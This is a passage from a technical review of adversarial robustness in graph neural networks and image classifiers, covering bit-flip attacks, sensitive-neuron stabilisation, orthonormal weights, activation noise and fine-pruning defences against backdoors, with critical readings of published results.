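In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) found the opposite pattern in image networks, where early layers were usually the most vulnerable. Flipping the signs of two carefully chosen weights in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, reduced its accuracy by 99.8%, although up to 100,000 random sign flips barely affected many image networks. They target large weights in early layers and change at most one per filter, because a second change in the same filter can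 partly cancel the first. An attacker with several flips may therefore do more damage by spreading them over several neurons than by concentrating them on one.

### How few flips can make two graphs look alike

Kummer, Gansterer and Kriege (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, calculate how many flips would always be enough to make a GNN confuse two nodes or graphs that it could previously distinguish. Their argument starts with a single layer. Two nodes with different inputs remain distinguishable if at least one neuron gives them different outputs. To remove every difference, the attacker can set to zero all the weights that multiply the entries in which the two inputs differ. The number of flips this takes is at most of the order of

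differing entries × neurons in the layer × bits per weight

ReLU makes the attacker's job easier. If a neuron's input is negative at both nodes, ReLU outputs zero at both, and the difference disappears. The attacker can make the inputs negative by flipping the signs of weights instead of erasing them. Each weight has only one sign bit, so the last factor in the formula drops out.

For example, suppose a carbon atom's only neighbour is another carbon, and an oxygen atom's only neighbour is another oxygen. The features record only the element, and GIN adds each atom's features to its neighbour's, so the two inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which differ in two entries. With 16 neurons and 32-bit weights, erasing the relevant weights takes at most 2 × 16 × 32 = 1,024 flips. If the neurons use ReLU and have no biases, 32 sign flips are enough, because once every weight is negative, all 16 neurons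 output zero for both atoms. Sometimes a single flip is enough, for instance if the inputs differ in one entry and only one neuron responds to the difference.

The example also shows why it matters whether linked nodes are alike. An atom surrounded by its own element has only one nonzero entry in its input, while an atom with many kinds of neighbour has several. Two mixed neighbourhoods can therefore differ in more entries, and the attacker has to disable more weights. For the first layer, Kummer and colleagues estimate the number of differing entries as

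2 × highest number of links × (1 − H) × (1 − P)

- H is the share of links that join nodes with the same label. The label here is an input feature, such as the element, and not the class that the model predicts.
- P is the chance that two randomly chosen nodes have a link between them, which is close to zero in a large dataset.

The estimate can't exceed the number of different labels. If there are 20 labels and no node has more than ten links, the estimate is about 2 when H is 0.9 and about 16 when H is 0.2. With 16 ReLU neurons, these values give about 32 and 256 sign flips. The formula fails when H is exactly 1. It gives zero, but the all-carbon and all-oxygen inputs above still differ in two entries.

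These are upper limits, so a network with a lower number will not necessarily fail sooner than another. Kummer and colleagues therefore ran 101,250 tests on ten datasets. In each test, they flipped between 1% and 95% of the chosen type of bit in a layer and counted how many different graphs the GNN could still tell apart. Networks with ReLU were clearly more vulnerable to sign flips than networks with the smoother functions sigmoid and SiLU.

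The effect of like-linked nodes was much weaker. The correlation between H and the loss of distinctions was only 0.099 for flips in the first layer and was not significant in deeper layers. The networks were also untrained and had random weights, so the tests could not measure classification errors. A trained model can lose some distinctions harmlessly, such as those between two molecules of the same class. The estimate also does not cover Cora, because each paper's features list many words instead of a single label.

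### Neurons as bait

If attackers search for the most damaging neurons, a defender can influence which ones they find. *Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea from image networks to GNNs. The defence picks neurons whose weights strongly affect the model's error, multiplies their activations by a chosen factor and divides their outgoing weights by the same factor. As in the earlier rescaling examples, the predictions stay the same, apart from small rounding errors.

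The rescaled neurons are more attractive targets. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.8 and a flip adds 1.0 to one of its outgoing weights. The next neuron's input normally rises by 0.8, but it rises by 1.6 if the defender has doubled the activation. An attacker looking for the most harmful flip is therefore more likely to choose this neuron. The defender has kept a clean copy of its weights.

Kummer and colleagues tested the defence on 8-bit GINs that predict the properties of molecules. After 15 flips by their earlier attack, Crossfire restored every weight to its original value in 41% of cases, compared with 5% for NeuroPots, the image-network defence it builds on. Even after 55 flips, it recovered more than 99% of the model's original performance. These results cannot be attributed to the bait alone, because Crossfire also sets three-quarters of the weights to zero in advance and keeps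 checksums that help it locate changes in any neuron.

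## What happened when sensitive neurons were suppressed or stabilised in image networks?

A defender can try to stabilise the neurons that attacks disturb, rather than lure attackers towards certain neurons. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed σ, tried this in image classifiers. When they suppressed the sensitive neurons of a trained network, it mostly stopped working. They then trained networks to keep those neurons stable. Training on attacked images made the networks much more robust, and stabilising the neurons added a little more robustness. These experiments, and later ones that tested similar ideas, used image classifiers and malware detectors, not GNNs.

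### Do the neurons that move also matter?

Most of the experiments used two networks: VGG-16, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, trained on 200 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Zhang and colleagues used PGD to push images towards a chosen wrong class and kept the images on which the attack succeeded. They then ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer by σ and, separately, by importance, which they defined as

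importance = activation on the attacked image × weight for the wrong class

Neurons that moved further tended to contribute more to the error. The Spearman correlation between the rankings of neurons by movement and by contribution, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.43 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53. On ImageNet, it was above 0.40 for more than half of the classes. At a correlation of 0.43, one ranking accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other (0.43²).

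Part of the correlation comes from the definitions. A neuron with large activations tends to score highly on both measures, whether or not the attack exploits it. The definition of importance can also miss damage done by lowering a neuron's activation. Suppose two neurons each have a weight of 0.5 for the wrong class, and the attack raises one from 0.1 to 2.0 and lowers the other from 2.0 to 0.1. Both change by 1.9, but the first has an importance of 1.0 and the second has an importance of 0.05. Lowering the second could do just as much harm if that neuron was the main support for the true class.

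Zhang and colleagues also compared the top of each ranking, using a score based on how many edits would turn one list into the other. The average on CIFAR-10 was 0.55, which sounds like moderate agreement. By the formula they give, however, two lists of equal length with no neurons in common would score 0.5. (One class scored 0.46, which is impossible for lists of equal length, so they may have calculated the score differently.)

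### Shared weaknesses in early layers

The sensitive neurons in late layers varied with the wrong class the attacker chose, but those in early layers were largely the same for all ten target classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because early layers detect edges and textures, which every class shares, while late layers detect features of particular classes. A defender who protected the late neurons that one attack disturbs could therefore miss those that another attack uses.

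Activation scale could also explain some of the overlap. If a neuron's activations are several times larger than others in its layer, it will probably rank near the top under any attack.

### Turning sensitive neurons down

Zhang and colleagues tested whether sensitive neurons matter by multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of neurons in VGG-16 by a number below 1. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of other neurons chosen at random, and averaged the results over three draws.

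With a multiplier of 0.95, the two networks were about equally accurate on clean images, and the one with suppressed sensitive neurons was slightly more robust. This advantage disappeared as the multiplier fell. At about 0.7, the network with suppressed sensitive neurons could no longer classify even clean images, while the control network still worked.

This was an intervention, so it is better evidence than the correlation. It shows that the network needed its sensitive neurons for ordinary images. The control was imperfect, though, because σ tends to be higher for neurons with large activations. If a sensitive neuron's activation is 2.0 and another neuron's is 0.5, a multiplier of 0.7 removes 0.6 from the first and 0.15 from the second. A closer control would use neurons whose clean activations are equally large but barely change under attack.

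The effect may also have built up from layer to layer. If the scaling applied to all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, a signal that passed only through sensitive neurons would shrink to about half its size with a multiplier of 0.95, but to 1% with a multiplier of 0.7.

The small gain at 0.95 is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they designed new attacks for each scaled network. If they reused images designed to fool the original network, some could have failed simply because the network had changed.

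Suri and Evans also hoped to improve robustness by removing sensitive neurons, which they identified by Δ, the smallest change in a neuron's output that flips the prediction. Removing the most sensitive 20% from the last hidden layer lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing the least sensitive neurons had almost no effect, even when nearly half of the neurons were removed. No amount of pruning improved robustness while preserving accuracy. A neuron with a low Δ strongly influences the class scores, so it is not surprising that removing such neurons made the network worse.

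### What adversarial training does to neurons

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly by including them in its training data and updating them as its weights change. Zhang and colleagues trained one VGG-16 in the ordinary way and another on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. These were their accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
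|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| PGD, size 2 | 20.6% | 72.2% |
| PGD, size 8 | 0.1% | 37.2% |
| Strongest random noise | 39.9% | 79.5% |

The size is the most that the attacker can change any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

In the plotted layers, adversarial training lowered σ across all the neurons, not just the most sensitive ones, although the top 10% still changed more than the rest. The same pattern appeared in ResNet-18 and in a third network, Inception-V3. Adversarial training therefore seems to do more than repair a few faulty neurons.

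Smaller activations would also lower σ, but they cannot fully explain the drop, because the sensitivity ratio, which does not depend on scale, fell too. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, before ReLU, the ratio fell from 1.88 to 0.66 under the size 8 attack.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, examined whether attacks raised or lowered neuron activations in a different network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, attacks weakened neurons that supported the true class and strengthened neurons that counted against it. Adversarial training brought the activations on attacked images closer to those on clean ones. However, about 150 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer were still much too active under attack, and all of these 150 counted against the true class.

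It is hard to tell from these comparisons whether steadier neurons caused the robustness. Adversarial training changes every weight in the network, and a network that learns to keep its class scores steady will often have steadier neurons in its last layers too.

### Training sensitive neurons to stay still

The stabilising method that Zhang and colleagues propose acts on the neurons more directly. They start with an ordinarily trained network, attack its training images and list the top 10% of neurons in each chosen layer by σ. They then continue training with the loss

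total loss = adversarial training loss + λ Σ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / dim F(x)

- The adversarial training loss is the usual penalty for misclassifying images, including attacked ones.
- The sum runs over the sensitive neurons in the chosen layers. Each term measures how far one neuron moves, as in the formula for σ.
- λ sets how much the stabilising penalty counts. It was 5 for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet.

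If two sensitive neurons change by 0.2 and 0.1 and λ is 5, the penalty is 1.5. Training can reduce the penalty by making the neurons respond less to the attack, but it can also do so by rescaling them, as in the earlier examples, without changing any prediction. Since the loss penalises σ directly, the low σ of the stabilised networks is weak evidence that the method works as intended.

Accuracy under attack is a better test. These are the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with PGD at size 8:

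| Training method | Clean | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 37.4% | 13.4% |
| With sensitive neurons stabilised | 86.0% | 39.6% | 15.3% |
| With all neurons stabilised | 85.2% | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| With a random 10% stabilised | 83.5% | 35.5% | 13.8% |

The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network, so its results are not directly comparable with those for PGD with changes of a fixed size. Stabilising sensitive neurons also beat adversarial logit pairing, which stabilises the class scores instead of hidden neurons and reached 36.5% accuracy under PGD. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 13.0%, and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 64.0%.

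Adversarial training accounted for about 94% of the total improvement under PGD on CIFAR-10. Stabilising the sensitive neurons added 2.2 percentage points. The comparison with random neurons is the best evidence for the idea, because the choice of neurons made a difference of about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stabilising other neurons introduces "meaningless gradients" that interfere with training.

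The comparison with stabilising all neurons is less convincing. Including every neuron adds many more terms to the penalty, so the same λ would constrain the network more heavily. Zhang and colleagues do not report choosing a separate λ for that case, and they give the variation between runs only for the random selections.

The method worked best on CIFAR-10 when it was applied to the last six convolutional layers and the first seven were frozen. The frozen neurons remained about as sensitive as before, yet the network was more robust than the adversarially trained one. If that result holds under stronger attacks, the outputs of early-layer neurons can change a lot without doing much harm, provided later layers learn to compensate.

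Updating the list of sensitive neurons during training made little difference, with 39.4% accuracy under PGD compared with 39.6% for the fixed list.

Suri and Evans tried to limit a neuron's influence instead of its movement, using a training penalty that discouraged large differences between its outgoing weights and large contributions to any one class. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the penalty lowered PGD's success rate from 97.8% to 40.8% when they limited the overall size of the change to the image. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged (92.9%, compared with 93.0%). However, attacks aimed at individual neurons could fool this classifier more often than PGD when the limit applied to each pixel instead.

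### Later tests with stronger attacks

A defence can look stronger than it is when tested with PGD, because PGD relies on derivatives and the defence may make them misleading. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), stronger attacks defeated many defences that had looked strong for this reason, and AutoAttack, a fixed collection of varied attacks, became a standard test.

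Zhang and colleagues used PGD with only ten steps and did not use AutoAttack. They also tried two attacks that need no derivatives, SPSA and NAttack. The stabilised network classified 69.4% of the images correctly under SPSA and 44.5% under NAttack, compared with 39.6% under PGD, so there is no obvious sign that misleading derivatives were protecting it. But the two attacks might have been too weak to reveal this.

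Later researchers have tested two related methods, CAS and CIFS, more thoroughly. Both add a module that makes a preliminary prediction and uses it to select which neurons to suppress for each image. Yan and colleagues, who developed CIFS, found that CAS is seriously vulnerable to attacks on this preliminary prediction. When they used 100-step PGD to attack only the final prediction, a ResNet-18 with CAS classified 88.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 86.7% of clean images. When they attacked the preliminary prediction instead, accuracy fell to 43.2%, below the 44.7% of an adversarially trained network without CAS.

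Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested both methods again alongside their own, A3, which scales groups of neurons up or down. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 included these:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
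| With CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

CAS and CIFS both improved accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack. Yan and colleagues had reported that CIFS also raised accuracy under AutoAttack, from 44.0% to 46.2%, but they used only two of AutoAttack's attacks and 2,000 test images.

A3 improved accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack, but for different reasons. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off in the trained network, accuracy under PGD fell by 7.1 percentage points, about three-quarters of the gain over adversarial training, so most of that gain came from scaling the neurons during use. Under AutoAttack, switching the module off lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points of the 3.0-point gain, so most of the gain came from the way they trained the network. Completely suppressing one of the module's two groups of neurons, instead of scaling,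 gave about the same accuracy as switching the module off, while suppressing the other group reduced clean accuracy to 32.4%.

The comparison can also depend on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training as they start to overfit. Under 100-step PGD, Yan and colleagues measured 48.7% accuracy for CIFS and 44.7% for ordinary adversarial training at the end of training. At each network's best point in training, the figures were 49.8% and 49.5%, so CIFS mainly prevented the late decline. Some of the 2.2-point gain from stabilising sensitive neurons could also come from avoiding this decline, since that method needed far fewer passes through the data than adversarial training.

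These later tests do not include the stabilising method, so its small advantage could be real. But CIFS also gained 2.2 points under PGD in the 2026 tests and still did worse than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack.

### Resetting neurons with DeepProv

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) repairs trained image classifiers and malware detectors without changing their weights. It represents a network's response to each input as a graph, with active neurons as nodes and the weights between them as edges. It then trains a GNN to distinguish the graphs of clean inputs from those of attacked ones, and identifies the neurons that most influence the GNN's predictions. The GNN is used only for diagnosis.

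The repair switches off neurons that are active only under attack. It moves the activations of other selected neurons towards a value typical of clean inputs, keeping only the changes that improve accuracy under attack by more than they reduce clean accuracy. The best setting replaced the activation entirely with that value. A neuron fixed at one value carries no information about the input, so this is closer to removing the neuron than to restoring the activation it would have had without the attack.

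These are some of the results, with repairs selected separately for each attack:

| Network | Attack | Accuracy under attack, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | PGD | 3.5% → 74.6% | 97.7% → 97.0% |
| | APGD-DLR | 40.6% → 62.8% | 97.7% → 97.5% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD | 3.1% → 63.3% | 87.9% → 84.7% |
| | APGD-DLR | 4.1% → 26.3% | 87.9% → 85.5% |
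| Malware detector | Added program features | 52.6% → 87.9% | 95.4% → 95.0% |

APGD-DLR is an improved version of PGD. The gains are much larger than those from stabilising sensitive neurons, partly because the networks started with no defence. ResNet-18 also needed a separate detector to decide which images to repair. Ben Hmida and colleagues do not report an attack designed to evade both the detector and the repairs.

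Some findings seem to support the idea that vulnerability is concentrated in a few weak neurons. Repairing a single layer produced about 85% of the total improvement on average, and in some cases switching off one node improved robustness by 20%. But in the digit classifier, the most important layer was the input image itself. Resetting some of its 784 pixels raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 65.8%, while repairing the two hidden layers separately raised it to only 4.4% and 11.7%. The malware detector is better evidence for weak hidden neurons, because repairing its first hidden layer of 32 neurons was enough to raise accuracy under attack to 87.9%. However, its clean accuracy fell to 85.5% until the researchers also repaired other layers.

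Ben Hmida and colleagues' diagnosis suggests more widespread changes. They measured the share of influential nodes that were influential only under attack. It was about 98% for the digit classifier under FGSM, a one-step attack, about 80% for ResNet-18 under Square, an attack that uses no derivatives, and about 50% for another CIFAR-10 network under PGD.

Between 50% and 98% of the influential neurons differed between clean and attacked inputs, depending on the network and the attack. One would expect most of them to stay the same if attacks worked by disturbing a few weak neurons in an otherwise stable network. But these are shares of the influential neurons, not of the whole network. If 100 of a network's 1,000 neurons were influential, the ones that differed would make up only 5% to 10% of the total. A neuron can also help the GNN recognise an attack without causing the wrong prediction.

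The repairs did not always transfer between attacks, which is further evidence against a fixed set of weak neurons. In ResNet-18, repairs chosen for PGD raised accuracy under PGD to 63.3%, but those chosen for SPSA raised it only to 14.6%. Other repairs transferred well. For example, those chosen for FGSM raised accuracy under PGD to 65.9%.

### What may not carry over to graphs

The stabilising loss relies on the assumption that an attacked image still shows the same object, so a neuron should respond to it in the same way. In a citation graph, an added citation may be real information even if an attacker put it there. Training a neuron to ignore a false link could also make it ignore genuine ones. Changes to a graph are also harder to keep small, because an attacker can alter a pixel slightly but must add or remove a whole edge. Attacked graphs are harder to generate during training too,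 because the defender has to search through possible edges instead of using a derivative to adjust pixels.

A GCN also has fewer layers and neurons to suppress or stabilise. In VGG-16, stabilising the last six convolutional layers worked better than stabilising all 13, but a standard GCN has only one hidden layer. That layer has 16 neurons, so the most sensitive 10% would be one or two of them. Such a small network may not have the difference between weaknesses shared across classes in early layers and class-specific ones in late layers.

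Resetting a neuron for one image does not affect other images, but in a GCN, resetting it for one paper changes what the second layer passes to that paper's neighbours, including those the attack never reached. The defender would have to check whether a repair that corrects the targeted paper causes errors at others. If the stabilising loss averaged the change over all the papers in Cora, the disturbance at a single target would barely change the average.

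Both methods depend on comparing clean and attacked inputs. Zhang and colleagues had a clean copy of every attacked image, but a defender who receives a poisoned graph may have no clean version. The researchers could also keep using a list of neurons from the original network, whereas retraining on a poisoned graph may change which neurons are sensitive.

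## Can protecting hidden units make a graph neural network more robust?

Protecting hidden units can make a GNN more robust, but most of the evidence comes from methods that treat every neuron in a layer alike. A limited search of papers up to December 2026 found no GNN study that ranks neurons by how far an attack moves their activations and then repairs, masks, prunes or stabilises the highest-ranked ones. Wu and colleagues recommend such repairs but do not test them. Researchers have tested the idea in image networks. For example, the method in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (2019) suppresses the hidden features that shift most under attack.

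The earlier formula, ‖d‖ ‖w_j‖ cos θ, gives the change in a neuron's input when an attack changes the node's aggregated features by d. GNN researchers have mostly worked on whole layers, by limiting their weight vectors, adding noise to them or choosing better starting weights. They have removed individual neurons mainly to get rid of backdoors.

### Weight vectors at right angles

*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) introduced GCORN, a GCN whose weight matrices stay close to orthonormal. In an orthonormal matrix, every column has length 1 and any two columns are at right angles. Each column defines a neuron, so the constraint applies equally to every neuron.

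Because each neuron's weight vector has length 1, its input can change by at most ‖d‖. The weight vectors are also at right angles to each other, so the squared changes in the neurons' inputs can add up to at most ‖d‖². For example, if ‖d‖ is 1 and all 16 weight vectors in a layer pointed along d, every input would change by 1. With the vectors at right angles, one input can change by 1 while the others stay the same, or all 16 can change by 1/4. The constraint therefore limits the total squared change but does not determine whether it falls on a few neurons or many.

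For an attack that changes edges, Abbahaddou and colleagues prove a bound that, for a two-layer GCN, is

γ = ε ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖X‖ (1 + 2 ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖) / τ

- γ is an upper limit on the probability that a random change within the budget moves the model's output by more than τ.
- ε is the perturbation budget, measured as a distance between the clean and attacked graphs.
- ‖W₁‖ and ‖W₂‖ are the most that each layer's weights can stretch any vector. For an orthonormal matrix this is exactly 1.
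- ‖X‖ is the same measure for the feature table.

With orthonormal weights, the bound is 3ε‖X‖/τ. If each layer could instead double the length of a vector, the bound would be 12 times larger. However, ‖X‖ tends to grow with the size of the graph, so the bound can exceed 1, at which point it no longer limits the probability.

The bound for feature attacks also multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices, but size here means the largest sum of absolute weights in a column or row. Orthonormality limits these sums only loosely. On Cora, a neuron with 1,433 incoming weights and a weight vector of length 1 could have absolute weights that add up to about 38. The constraint fits the theory for edge attacks better, even though Abbahaddou and colleagues designed GCORN mainly for feature attacks.

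To keep the weights close to orthonormal, GCORN corrects each matrix several times whenever the network runs in training. The simplest version of the correction is

W ← W (I + ½ (I − WᵀW))

where I is the identity matrix and WᵀW contains the product of every pair of columns. If two columns of length 1 have a product of 0.5, the correction subtracts a quarter of each from the other, and their product falls to 0.03. A single column of length 1.2 shrinks to 0.94 after one correction and settles at 0.99 after two. The cost grows with the cube of the number of neurons but not with the size of the graph.

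The table shows accuracy after attacks on the features. Parseval regularisation is an older method from image recognition that also pushes weights towards orthonormality. OGBN-Arxiv is a larger citation network of computer science papers.

| Attack | Dataset | GCN | Parseval | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | Cora | 41.7% | 55.3% | 57.6% |
| PGD | Cora | 54.1% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
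| PGD | Citeseer | 52.3% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| PGD | OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Nettack | Cora | 60.9% | 67.5% | 68.3% |

On Cora, GCORN improved accuracy under PGD by 17 points and Parseval regularisation improved it by 14.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from constraining the weights, by either method. This evidence comes from an intervention on GNNs, but the comparison does not subtract each model's clean accuracy, so a model that was more accurate before the attack would also score higher.

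GCORN was the most accurate model in 8 of 12 tests in which attackers changed 10% of the edges. It did less well on PubMed, where its accuracy under Metattack was 71.8%, compared with 84.8% for the edge-weighting defence GNNGuard. Under DICE, which removes edges within classes and adds edges between them, it was slightly less accurate than an undefended GCN (78.1% against 79.4%).

A researcher could adapt this method to test selective protection by limiting only the incoming weight vectors of the most sensitive neurons, then comparing the result with limiting those of the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The outgoing weights would also need a limit, because otherwise they could grow to offset the smaller incoming weights, as in the earlier rescaling examples.

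Protecting selected neurons might not stop an attack, because the attack can exploit a direction that many neurons share. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) analyses feature attacks on a GCN without ReLU. In the strongest attack, the graph determines how much to change each node's features, with larger changes at well-connected nodes, and the model determines the direction of the change. Adversarial training then amounts to keeping the output stable along that direction. Any neuron will respond to a change in that direction unless its weight vector is perpendicular to it.

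### Adding noise to the activations

NoisyGNN adds random numbers to the activations in chosen layers, drawing them from the same bell curve for every neuron. Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, limit the noise to some layers because earlier work had found that noise in every layer could ruin a GNN's accuracy on new data. For a two-layer GCN under an edge attack, their bound is

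γ = 2 (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖X‖ ε)² / β

Here β is the variance of the noise. The output is now partly random, so γ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distributions on the attacked and clean graphs. This divergence measures how different two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical.

Adding noise lowers the bound without reducing how much an attack changes any neuron's activation. Suppose an attack lowers a neuron's average activation from 0.8 to 0.4. For two normal distributions with variance β and means 0.4 apart, the divergence is 0.4²/(2β), which is 0.8 when β is 0.1 and 0.2 when β is 0.4. The average activation falls by the same amount in both cases, but with more noise the fall is harder to distinguish from variation that the network has learned to tolerate. NoisyGNN could therefore work without reducing σ.

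A network could learn to reduce the noise's relative effect by making its activations larger. The bound accounts for this, since larger activations require larger weights, which raise γ again.

Ennadir and colleagues define robustness as an average over all the graphs within the budget. If 99 altered graphs leave the output unchanged and one changes it by 10, the average change is only 0.1. Robustness on average therefore does not guarantee robustness in the worst case, although they argue that it does because the average includes the worst graphs. Their bound still applies to the worst case, because its proof limits the change for each altered graph separately.

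The next table compares accuracies after Metattack changed 10% of the edges. The results for NoisyGCN, the GCN version of NoisyGNN, come from Ennadir and colleagues, and the others come from Abbahaddou and colleagues.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 73.0% | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| NoisyGCN | 74.5% | 70.4% | 73.3% |
| GCORN | 77.3% | 73.7% | 71.8% |
| GNNGuard | 74.4% | 68.8% | 84.8% |

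The two studies' results for the same defences differ by up to 4.5 percentage points, so NoisyGCN's 1.5-point lead over the undefended GCN on Cora is weak evidence that it helps. Its leads on Citeseer and PubMed are stronger evidence.

Ennadir and colleagues also ran a cleaner test by adding noise to models that already had another defence. When Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, noise raised accuracy from 69.5% to 72.4% for a GCN with GNNGuard, and from 66.7% to 69.6% for a GCN trained after deleting edges between dissimilar papers.

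NoisyGCN also trains faster than GNNGuard. It took 1.3 seconds on Cora and 2.4 seconds on PubMed, while GNNGuard took 29 seconds and 12 minutes. On the clean Cora graph, NoisyGCN was 83.2% accurate and GNNGuard was 77.5% accurate.

The results on OGBN-Arxiv are less encouraging. Under a PGD attack on the features, NoisyGCN reached 64.9% accuracy, while the undefended GCN in Abbahaddou and colleagues' study reached 67.5%. The two studies give identical figures for three other defences under this attack, so the comparison is probably fair. If it is, the noise made the network less robust to this attack.

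### Starting weights and training time

A GNN's robustness also depends on the random weights it starts with and how long it trains. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2025), the bound for feature attacks again multiplies the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. This time, it limits the size of each matrix after t training steps by

2ᵗ ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹ ‖W*‖

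where W₀ is the starting matrix and W* is the one that training is approaching. The powers of 2 arise because, under the proof's assumptions, a training step can at worst double the distance between the current weights and W*. Smaller starting weights and fewer steps both lower the limit, which in turn limits how far the neurons can move.

The bound is too large to be useful as a numerical guarantee. The networks trained for 300 steps, so it multiplies the starting size by 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Ennadir and colleagues point out that a low learning rate replaces the 2 with a number closer to 1. If that number were 1.01, the factor after 300 steps would be about 20. Even then, the case for the method depends on the experiments.

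GCNs were trained on Cora and Citeseer and attacked with Metattack and PGD, which changed between 10% and 40% of the edges. As training went on, clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then fell. Starting weights with a wider spread made the attacks more damaging. When the attacks changed 30% or 40% of the edges, the choice of spread made a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points in some cases. In an ordinary network that recognised handwritten digits, the best and worst methods of setting the starting weights differed by about 60 points under attack.

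The GCN results come from interventions, but these act on whole layers because every neuron in a layer draws its starting weights from the same distribution. The results also do not show which neurons became more stable.

Rare words may explain part of the effect. As noted earlier, training can leave the weights for words that never appear near a labelled paper at their random starting values. An attacker can bring them into play by linking the target to a paper that contains such words. Suppose the false neighbour has 20 of these words and makes up a third of the new average. If the starting weights have a typical size of 0.5, the words change each neuron's input by about 0.75. If the typical size is 0.05, the change is about 0.07. (Weight decay, a common training rule that gradually shrinks every weight, would reduce this effect.)

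Better starting weights add no computing time, but there is a limit to how small they can be. If they are all zero or all the same, the neurons can remain copies of one another and the network learns poorly. Stopping training when accuracy under attack peaks may reduce clean accuracy. To find that peak, the defender has to attack the model repeatedly during training, and the peak might come at a different time under a different attack.

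### Pruning idle neurons to remove a backdoor

Defenders have a clearer reason to single out neurons when a model has a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears, so some neurons may be active only when the trigger is present. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) introduced a defence based on this idea. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons by average activation and removes the least active ones first. The defender then briefly trains the network on clean data, which restores some of the lost accuracy.

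In the original tests on face, speech and traffic-sign recognition, the backdoors stopped working only after the defender removed 68% to 82% of the neurons. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed, so these networks had a lot of spare capacity.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models*, Wang, Karim and colleagues (2025) tried fine-pruning on a model that generates molecules. The model starts with a random graph and removes the noise step by step. It is a graph transformer, a relative of the GCN in which every node can exchange information with every other node. The attacker inserted a trigger, three atoms joined by bonds that almost never occur, into 5% of the training molecules. The model produces chemically invalid molecules when generation starts from a random distribution chosen by the attacker.

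The defender pruned the least active neurons and then trained the model on clean molecules for five passes through the data. The last column subtracts the share of invalid molecules that the model produces when the backdoor is inactive.

| Neurons pruned | Attack success | Valid molecules, backdoor inactive | Extra invalid molecules due to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 97 points |
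| 10% | 95% | 97% | 92 points |
| 20% | 67% | 97% | 64 points |
| 30% | 54% | 86% | 40 points |
| 40% | 47% | 55% | 2 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning cannot remove the backdoor selectively, noting that 47% of attacks still succeed after the heaviest pruning. But they count any invalid molecule as a successful attack, and 45% of the molecules this heavily pruned model produces are invalid even without an attack. The backdoor therefore has little effect at this point, but only because the model largely no longer works.

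The result for pruning 20% of neurons is more promising, because attack success fell by a third with no measurable loss of validity. Pruning probably caused most of that fall, since further training on clean molecules without pruning left attack success at 99%, even after 100 passes. Some of the least active neurons therefore seem to have contributed more to the backdoor than to normal generation. To confirm this, the researchers would have to compare the result with that of pruning a random 20%.

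### When the backdoor shares its neurons

Pruning works poorly if the backdoor uses neurons that the model also needs for clean inputs. In this invented example, the attacker's chosen class trails by 0.8 on a clean input, and both neurons have an outgoing weight of 1 for that class:

| Neuron | Average activation, clean | Activation with trigger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 1.50 | 1.48 |
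| Q | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Fine-pruning removes P first because it barely activates on clean inputs. The class then trails by 0.82, but the trigger still adds 1.00 through Q, so the backdoor still works. Removing Q would stop the backdoor but would also remove an activation of 1.00 that the model relies on for clean inputs. Ranking the neurons by σ, with the trigger as the attack, would identify both P and Q, but removing Q would still affect clean inputs in the same way.

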